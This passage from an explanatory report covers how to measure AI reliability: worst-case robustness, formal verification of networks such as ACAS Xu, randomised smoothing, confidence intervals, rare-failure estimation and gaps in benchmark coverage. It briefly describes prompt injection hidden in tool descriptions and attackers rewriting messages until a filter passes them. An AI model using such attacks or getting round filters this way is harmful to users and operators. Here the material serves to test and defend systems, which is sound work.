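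Most of the results so far measure average-case robustness, which is the share of right answers over all inputs and all permitted changes. But an adversary needs only one change that works. Worst-case robustness is the share of inputs for which the system gives the right answer under every permitted change.

Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose someone can photograph each invoice in 1,000 slightly different ways, and the building firm's system misreads each invoice in exactly one of them. Its average-case accuracy is 99.9% and its worst-case accuracy is 0%. The firm should use the average if site managers take the photographs without thinking about the system, but the worst case if a dishonest supplier can try all 1,000 ways and submit the photograph that raises the total.

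Testers estimate worst-case robustness by attacking the system, searching for a change that causes a mistake. They report either the system's accuracy under attack or the share of attacks that succeed. In a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, cited in *AgentCheck*, attackers hid instructions in the description that tells an agent what a tool does. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against the most susceptible agent, so the figure isn't an estimate for a typical agent.

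A failed search for harmful inputs proves little, because a better search might find some. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with results from an annual contest for programs that analyse neural networks. One set of 60 problems included harmful inputs that its makers had hidden from standard search methods. A simple program that relied on such a method found none of them, while the program that won the contest found harmful inputs in 45 of the problems.

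A defence can survive every known attack without fixing the weakness those attacks exploit. Many attacks change an input in small steps, at each step choosing the change that brings the system closest to a mistake. A defence that scrambles the signal used to choose these changes stops the search from working but may leave the harmful inputs in place. An attacker who knows about the defence can then search for them using another method. Similarly, a filter for malicious messages will recognise the attacks it was trained on, but an attacker who can test messages against it can keep rewriting them until one passes. A fair test of a defence therefore needs attackers who know how it works and have time to adapt to it.

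RobustBench, launched in 2020, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks. It gave researchers a common way to compare defences and exposed many weak ones, but a fixed set of attacks can only give an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

Image classifiers are still far from robust by this standard. Ladner and colleagues describe six recent networks trained to be provably robust. Two results come from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. In these pictures, each colour value runs from 0 to 255, and an adversary may change every value by a fixed number of steps:

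| Permitted change per value | Normal accuracy | Proved accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The proved accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which a program has proved that no permitted change alters the answer. The program ran out of time on the undecided pictures, so the true worst-case accuracy in the first row lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. People would hardly notice a change of two steps. The training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, of which ordinary networks classify well over 90% correctly.

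### Proving how a small network behaves

For some networks, a program can prove what the worst case is instead of searching for it. The standard example is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 artificial neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and it scores five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

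A neural network that helps a drone avoid collisions must not advise "no turn" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone. A test could try a million such encounters and still miss one that violates this safety property. To prove the property, a verification program writes down the permitted range of each input and all the network's calculations. It then adds the opposite of the property, which is that "no turn" has the lowest score and is therefore the network's advice, and searches for an input that satisfies all of these conditions. If it finds one, that input is an example of a situation where the network gives dangerous advice. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

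Each neuron computes a weighted sum *z* and outputs max(0, *z*), a rule called ReLU. Standard methods for linear equations could easily handle the weighted sums alone, but ReLU makes the problem hard because it creates two cases for each neuron, depending on whether *z* is positive.

A tiny network with one input and two neurons shows how this works. Let *x* lie between 0 and 1, and let

*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

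*h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, 1 − 2*x*)

*y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>

The property to prove is that the output *y* never exceeds 1.5. A quick method calculates the range of each neuron separately. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so this method shows only that *y* is at most 2, which doesn't prove the property. The program then splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least 0.5, the second neuron gives 0 and *y* = 2*x* − 1, which is at most 1. If *x* is below 0.5, the first neuron gives 0 and *y* = 1 − 2*x*, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the property holds. The quick method failed because it ignored that the two neurons are never both large.

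With 300 neurons, there could be up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. *Reluplex* (2017) made the ACAS Xu networks manageable by avoiding most of the splits into separate cases. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the algorithm first solves the linear part and lets some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repairs them one by one and splits a neuron into two cases only when repairs are not enough. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the procedure as sound and complete, meaning its proofs are correct and it always reaches an answer given enough time.

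The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Today's leading programs calculate much tighter ranges than the quick method above, split the problem where necessary and process many cases at once on graphics chips. In the 2026 contest, three of them solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found inputs that violated the other 47.

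### The largest networks so far

The largest network in the 2026 contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for this network. Each property concerned limited changes to a particular picture, affecting anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values.

How hard a network is to verify depends on its size, its design and how many of its inputs can vary. The contest included other networks with more than 60 million parameters, but they had only two or five inputs that could vary. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain more complicated calculations than ReLU. The contest's two transformer image classifiers had only about 70,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties set for them.

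*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried a related method on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. In 40% of 50 samples, the method certified that tiny changes to the numbers representing the input would not change the model's next fragment of text. This result used a safety factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates were false. Because the researchers chose the factor by experiment, the result is not a strict proof. Current leading language models are far larger, and users want to know much more about them than whether the next fragment stays the same.

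People are also using AI to help build the provers. Two researchers created Vibecheck, which came second in the contest, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It had no recorded wrong answers in the main track.

### Randomised smoothing

Another method works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the best-known version. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

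Suppose the network answers "cat" for a share *p*<sub>A</sub> of the noisy copies, and the runner-up, "dog", for a share *p*<sub>B</sub>. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The majority answer then cannot change if an adversary moves the picture by a distance of less than

*R* = (*σ*/2) [Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>)]

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.01) is about −2.33. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.99 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.01, the certified radius *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

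The formula works because moving the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. If the picture moves by a distance *r*, the share of "cat" can fall no lower than Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − *r*/*σ*) and the share of "dog" can rise no higher than Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>) + *r*/*σ*), regardless of how the network works. In the example, both limits reach 50% when *r* is about 1.16, so "cat" keeps its lead at any shorter distance.

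The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.16 lets an adversary change one value all the way from 0 to 1. But if the adversary spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a VGG-16 picture, each can move by only 0.003, less than one step on a 255-step scale.

More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify, so *p*<sub>A</sub> may fall. Each answer requires many runs of the network. The system estimates the two shares from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the tester sets in advance.

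*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the same reasoning to attacks that change some of the labels in the training data.

### What a proof leaves out

Both kinds of proof cover every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody has thought of, but none outside it. A guarantee against small changes in colour does not cover a rotated picture or images from a new hospital. The proofs also do not show that the answer is right, since a network can meet the guarantee while calling a cat a dog under every permitted change.

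The ACAS Xu proofs cover a single piece of advice from a network that has received correct measurements. They don't show that the sensors work or that following the network's advice over time keeps two aircraft apart. Some programs, such as CORA from the Technical University of Munich, can analyse a network together with a mathematical model of the vehicle it controls, but the result depends on how accurate that model is.

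Translating a requirement about language into a region of numbers is even harder. One set of contest problems concerned small classifiers that recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its makers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted each rewording into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. In 662 of 1,080 boxes, provers found a point that the classifier got wrong. But that point may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and a successful proof covered only rewordings that fall inside the box.

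The provers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs in the contest gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect; the winner gave one. Most of the errors came from a single program with a bug in how it reported its results. Rounding can also cause errors, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but the network runs on a computer that rounds. A case very close to the limit can therefore give a different result in use.

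The contest usually detects a false proof only when another program finds an input that breaks the property. On the small transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, 77 more than the overall winner. ACT may be unusually good at this task, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the makers of these problems had already removed most cases with known harmful inputs. The organisers hope eventually to require each program to produce a proof when it reports that a property holds.

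## How many tests are enough?

Proofs cover only narrow properties of fairly small networks, so most claims about AI systems rest on a sample of test results. The sample size needed depends on the claim. A hundred tasks can separate a good system from a poor one, but showing that a system fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million tests without a failure.

### The error bar on a pass rate

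If a system passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This is the typical distance between the score and the system's true success rate on tasks of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. If testers repeated the whole test many times with new tasks, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. For a score of 90%, the margins are:

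| Number of tasks | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points |
| 100 | ±5.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

The building firm's invoice reader got 985 of 1,000 scans right, which gives an interval from about 97.7% to 99.3%. It passed verification because the specification concerned those particular scans, but its true accuracy on similar scans could be slightly below the 98% the firm wanted.

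*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies these methods to language models, drawing on the design of experiments in other sciences. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends that developers report the standard error and the number of questions beside every score. The confidence interval accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's answers. Contamination, a wrong answer key or careless grading can make a score wrong by much more than the interval suggests.

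### Related questions and repeated runs

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the firm's 1,000 test invoices come from 100 suppliers, with ten invoices each. A system that misreads one of a supplier's invoices will probably misread others, so these invoices contain less information than 1,000 from different suppliers. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

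Here *m* is the number of tasks in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all the tasks in a group pass or fail together. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. With ten invoices per supplier and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 invoices are as informative as about 182 independent ones. At a score of 90%, the margin of error grows from ±1.9 points to ±4.4.

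Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains 250 school maths problems in ten languages each. The last column below follows from the increase in the standard error:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | about 1,030 |
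| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has just over a third as many questions as DROP but gives almost three times as much information about a model's general success rate.

Failures can also cluster in time. Pan and colleagues analysed how often test cars in California left autonomous mode between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Once the researchers allowed for this extra variation, they could no longer distinguish the company's apparent improvement from no change.

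Repeated runs of one task form a group too. In one of Miller's examples, the success rates of different tasks range evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes the correlation between runs of the same task 1/3. Running 100 tasks ten times each gives a design effect of 4, so the 1,000 runs are only as informative as 250 tasks run once each. Even unlimited reruns of the 100 tasks would be no more informative than 300 tasks run once each. A rerun adds nothing for the airline's steady agent, which gets the same result every time it repeats a request, but for the erratic agent, which has the same 90% chance of success on every request, a rerun is as informative as a new request.

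Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce the number of reruns. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model gets a question right whenever that chance is above 50% and wrong otherwise. This makes the scores differ more from question to question, which triples the part of the variance that reruns cannot remove.

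### Comparing two systems

When two systems attempt the same tasks, the tester can subtract one result from the other on each task and calculate the standard error of the differences. This method, called a paired comparison, removes much of the noise because the same tasks tend to be hard for both systems.

Suppose system A reads 920 of 1,000 invoices correctly and system B reads 900. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a difference of 2 points with a margin of ±2.5, so B might be better. But both systems were right on 880 of the same invoices and both were wrong on 60, while only A was right on 40 and only B on 20. The paired margin, which depends on the 60 invoices that only one system read correctly, is ±1.5 points. This gives an interval from 0.5 to 3.5 points, which is reasonable evidence that A is better on invoices of this kind. A buyer who has only the developers' published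 averages cannot do this calculation, because it requires each system's result on each task.

Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a comparison needs. Under plausible assumptions about how scores vary, a benchmark needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, if the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a 1-point difference would take nine times as many.

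Many agent benchmarks are much smaller than that. With similar assumptions and three runs per task, a comparison on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks would reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more. On the corrected version of those tasks, GPT-5 scored 6.8 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4, a difference that may well be due to chance.

### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

Whether reruns can replace new tasks depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on the exact questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of similar questions.

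Uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes only from variation between runs, so a tester can make the interval as narrow as they like with enough reruns. Generalized accuracy has additional uncertainty from the choice of questions, which reruns cannot remove. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, the simple formula above gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model won on a benchmark without good evidence that it was better at that kind of question.

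Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, the probability *p* that a model answers a question correctly satisfies

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

The method estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and assumes the difficulties follow a particular distribution, such as the normal curve. A model with ability 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method uses all the models' answers to estimate the difficulties, so it can get more information from the same data.

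The researchers applied it to 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual exam). On GPQA-Diamond, its estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions were difficult for the models.

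The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. The models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about judging whether arguments are valid. Their results varied more between questions on the table task, while their answers to the same question were less consistent on the argument task. Adding questions would therefore help more with the tables, and rerunning each question would help more with the arguments.

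The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. A harder problem, which also affects the simple formula, is that nobody draws benchmark questions at random from a defined population. Miller calls the population hypothetical and unseen. An interval for "similar questions" therefore covers only questions that the same writers might have produced in the same way. The building firm's interval for clean scans does not apply to phone photographs, however many scans the firm tests.

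### When nothing fails

The simple formula doesn't work when a system passes every test. A score of 100 out of 100 gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the tester can be certain the system never fails.

A better approach starts from the chance of a clean run. If a system fails each test independently with probability *p*, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The tester finds the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

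(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a system passes every test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. After 100 tests with no failures, the bound is about 3%. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such tests, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000, which is three months of the building firm's invoices. The true rate may be much lower than the bound.

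If a system passes every test, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests at 95% confidence, or 4.6 divided by that number at 99%. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so a tester who sees one needs roughly 4,700 tests in total to support a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If the developer repairs the fault, the count should start again, because the repair could have introduced a new one.

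Estimating a low failure rate takes far more tests than showing that it is below a limit. Under the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 runs takes 300,000 tests without a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) calculates that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million tests.

### Driverless cars and flight software

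*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

A car twice as safe as human drivers would have only about a 22% chance of passing this test by completing 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distance needed when some deaths occur. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

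Testing for more common events takes far less driving. The same report gives 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The fleet could show that it matches the injury rate by driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, which would take about two months. For the crash rate, it would need 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, or about one month. But fewer minor crashes would not prove that a car causes fewer deaths.

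*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the normal curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula for a run with no deaths, and it matters little for the 11 billion, over which about 100 deaths would be expected. The objection is stronger for large improvements. For a car twice as safe as human drivers, RAND's simpler formula, which ignores the chance of missing a real improvement, gives a test distance over which only about three deaths would be expected. The estimates also concern test driving before release, and driverless fleets have since covered many more miles while carrying passengers.

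Aircraft software has to meet an even stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight be one in a billion. A system that just met it would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

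In 1993, researchers at NASA examined two shortcuts. One is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and extend the line. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

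The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, and in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testers could measure how often versions fail together, but for very reliable systems this takes as long as testing the whole system.

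Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently in use but run quickly in tests. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. Many uses of language models are closer to this exception than to flight control. A developer can process a year's invoices in a day by running many copies of the model at once, provided that a person or program can check the answers.

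Others have been somewhat more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that such measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in all of them. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concluded that we can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. These views are compatible, since testing can often demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 but usually not 1 in a billion.

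### Testing where failures are likely

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by choosing inputs that are more likely to fail, then correcting for that choice. Suppose 1% of the building firm's invoices are handwritten, and a tester makes half of a 2,000-invoice test handwritten. If 40 of the handwritten invoices fail, each failure counts as only a fiftieth, because handwriting is fifty times as common in the test as in normal use. The estimated failure rate is

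40 × (1/50) / 2,000 = 0.0004

or 4 in 10,000. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 handwritten invoices and would probably include one failure at most.

This estimate assumes that printed invoices hardly ever fail. All 1,000 of those tested passed, but by the rule of three their failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which is more than seven times the overall estimate. Importance sampling measures known weaknesses efficiently, but it cannot rule out weaknesses elsewhere.

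Kim and colleagues automated the search for inputs that models get wrong. They varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to create about 100,000 versions of each, and let three small models answer by majority vote. Failures clustered strongly around certain values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. The program tested a batch of versions, shifted the next batch towards values that had led to failures, and repeated this ten times.

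In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer test problems than random sampling for the same precision. The median gain was about 4.6 times across the 17 combinations of model and problem for which the researchers report results with the largest number of votes, and one combination showed no gain. They also left out combinations with too few failures to study, where a tester would need help most. The method did distinguish between models that ordinary scores could not separate. On one problem, two models with over 99.9% accuracy had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

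The same idea applies to repeated answers to a single request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and to 74% when it had 10,000 attempts at each. A model judged whether the answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes could greatly distort the 74% figure. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer within 10,000 attempts, even if none did.

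To avoid so many attempts, the researchers steered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then gave less weight to answers that the steering had made more likely. The estimates matched those from plain repetition but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But small changes to a request's wording could change the failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a low rate for one wording is weak evidence of a low rate for another.

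Steering can also miss some kinds of failure, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. If the altered model almost never produces a failure that the original model sometimes does, most samples will leave it out and the estimate will usually be too low. When the failure does appear, its weight is so large that the estimate jumps. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and spend more effort on half-finished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. Their gain depends on recognising such answers from the model's internal activity.

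### Stress tests and earlier evidence

A stress test makes conditions harder than normal to bring out failures sooner. Pan and colleagues describe testers who run a system through more tasks, corrupt its inputs or introduce faults in its tools. The results show what can go wrong and whether the system recovers, but a failure rate under stress is not the rate in use. To estimate the rate in use from it, the tester has to know how often the stressful conditions occur. The building firm could do this for phone photographs because it knew they made up 30% of its invoices. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often attackers will send an agent malicious instructions.

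Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new tests needed. In Bayesian statistics, the tester expresses existing knowledge as a probability distribution and updates it with each result. If a similar system's record is equivalent to 2,000 tests without a failure, 1,000 more such tests support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. But two-thirds of that evidence depends on the judgement that the old record applies to the new system. A supplier who cites years of use without a reported failure as evidence should also show that customers used the product in the same way and would have noticed its mistakes.

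### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Developers can also try to predict failures that their tests are too small to reveal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each request's chance of producing a harmful answer, even when no such answer had appeared. They then measured how the highest of these chances grew with the number of requests, and extended the trend to larger numbers of requests.

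Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10<sup>−6</sup>) chance of producing harm, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>) chance. Under the researchers' main method, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The most dangerous request in 10,000 would then have about a 1-in-460 (10<sup>−2.7</sup>) chance, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who tested only 1,000 requests might see no failures and still expect some after release.

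When the researchers used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of tests of the most dangerous request, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. This difference matters because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes a false alarm or wastes effort.

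The forecasts assume that people will send the same kinds of request after release as in the test, and that the trend will continue. The line is fitted to only the ten highest values, so a different test sample can change it considerably. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against up to 90,000 requests, but a popular model receives billions. Butler and Finelli's objection to extending a trend in bug repairs also applies to forecasts beyond the tested range.

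### When some failures cost more

All these methods count failures, but a buyer usually cares about the harm the failures cause. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its average severity, and note that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic.

Suppose one invoice reader makes an error on 1% of invoices, and each error costs £20 to fix. Another makes an error on only 0.1%, but one in a hundred of its errors sends £50,000 to the wrong company. Over 10,000 invoices, the first costs the firm £2,000 and the second costs about £5,200 on average. The second system's expensive error occurs once in 100,000 invoices, so a test of 3,000 would almost certainly miss it and make that system look much better. To show that such errors are rarer than 1 in 100,000, the firm would need to test 300,000 invoices without finding one.

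Limiting the damage from an error can be cheaper than further testing. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If one error can cost £50,000, the expected loss could be as high as £50 per invoice. If a clerk has to approve every payment above £1,000 and catches the errors among them, that maximum falls to £1. Without the clerk, the firm would need 150,000 clean tests to reach the same maximum.

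## Where are benchmarks missing, and why?

The building firm can test its invoice reader because it has thousands of invoices and a clerk can work out the correct total for each. Many other organisations have no public benchmark that covers their work, often because the work itself makes one hard to build.

### What existing benchmarks cover

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with the work that people do in the United States. They sampled 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks and had GPT-5 match each one to occupations and skills in a government catalogue. In a check of 90 tasks, people and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

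The tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Some other fields get very little attention even though people in them also work mostly on computers:

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Dealing with other people is part of most jobs but hardly appears in the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark makers favour work whose instructions are easy to write and whose results are easy to check. That is probably part of the explanation. Another part may be that the makers are often programmers and that AI companies earn money from coding tools.

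Estimates of coverage depend on how finely researchers divide up the work. GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks, covers 48% of the fields that Wang and colleagues used. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) divides work into 55 industries and finds that GDPval covers only 16 (29%). The paper introduces a benchmark with tasks from all 55, taken from real projects by more than 300 practitioners. That averages only five or six practitioners per industry, so a company can't assume that the benchmark covers a particular job in its own industry.

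### Disagreement about what counts as good

People have to decide which mistakes matter most before they can write a scoring rule. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples with opposite priorities. A filter that selects videos for children should avoid showing anything harmful, even if it hides many suitable videos. A shop that uses cameras to detect shoplifters may accept false alarms if the system catches most thieves.

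Suppose two filters each sort 1,000 videos, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable videos shown | 599 of 900 | 890 of 900 |
| Harmful videos shown | 1 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 97.0% |

A benchmark that ranked filters by accuracy would put the lenient one far ahead, but many parents would choose the strict one.

Wang and colleagues point out that in management and law the goal is often ambiguous. Two experienced managers may disagree about whether a plan to reorganise a department is any good, so researchers who want to score such a plan have to adopt somebody's standard. For example, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) scored the ethics of consulting proposals written by Anthropic's Claude models. Its eight criteria came from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. This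 made sense for a study of Claude, but a bank or a charity might have chosen different criteria.

### Answers that are expensive or slow

*Agents' Last Exam* notes that GDPval and a similar benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, depend on expensive human grading. If a specialist who charges £100 an hour needed an hour to grade each of GDPval's 220 tasks, a single run would cost £22,000. Five runs to measure consistency would cost £110,000, and the developer would have to pay again after every update.

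*Agents' Last Exam* instead uses programs to check each result against a list of requirements. This makes the test easy to repeat but limits it to requirements that a program can check. For example, it is easier to write a program that confirms a budget adds up than one that assesses whether the budget is sensible.

Benchmarks are also missing where it takes years to learn whether an AI's output was good. A weak clause in a contract may cause no trouble until the two sides have a dispute. By the time courts had ruled on enough AI-written contracts to make a benchmark, the models that wrote them would be long out of date. The sample would also be biased, because contracts that cause no dispute never reach a court.

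### Private data and local rules

The best test material is often in records the owner can't publish. Tamponi and colleagues mention that a medical system may have to cope with different scanners, radiation doses and patient sizes. A hospital would need scans from its own patients to test a system on its particular mix of these, and it usually couldn't put those scans online. NIST's AITE programme lets organisations test models on unpublished data, but it began with only three tests.

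Models also perform worse in unfamiliar languages and cultural settings, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A town council that wants to answer tenants' questions in Somali under its own housing rules can't rely on a score from an English benchmark. But outside researchers have little reason to build a benchmark for this purpose because it would help hardly anyone except the council, whereas a set of programming tasks is useful to companies all over the world.

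### Changing surroundings, people and other agents

People react to what a system does, and those reactions are difficult to reproduce in a fixed set of tasks. Patients, for example, may leave out a symptom or misunderstand the reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in pre-release tests and in the real world. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the policy site OECD.AI, reports a growing consensus among governments and experts that the gap exists.

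A system's surroundings can also include other AI agents. Srinivasan and colleagues asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs, one agent did the whole job, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight coder agents, which could not message one another. Most combinations of model and arrangement had about 30 runs.

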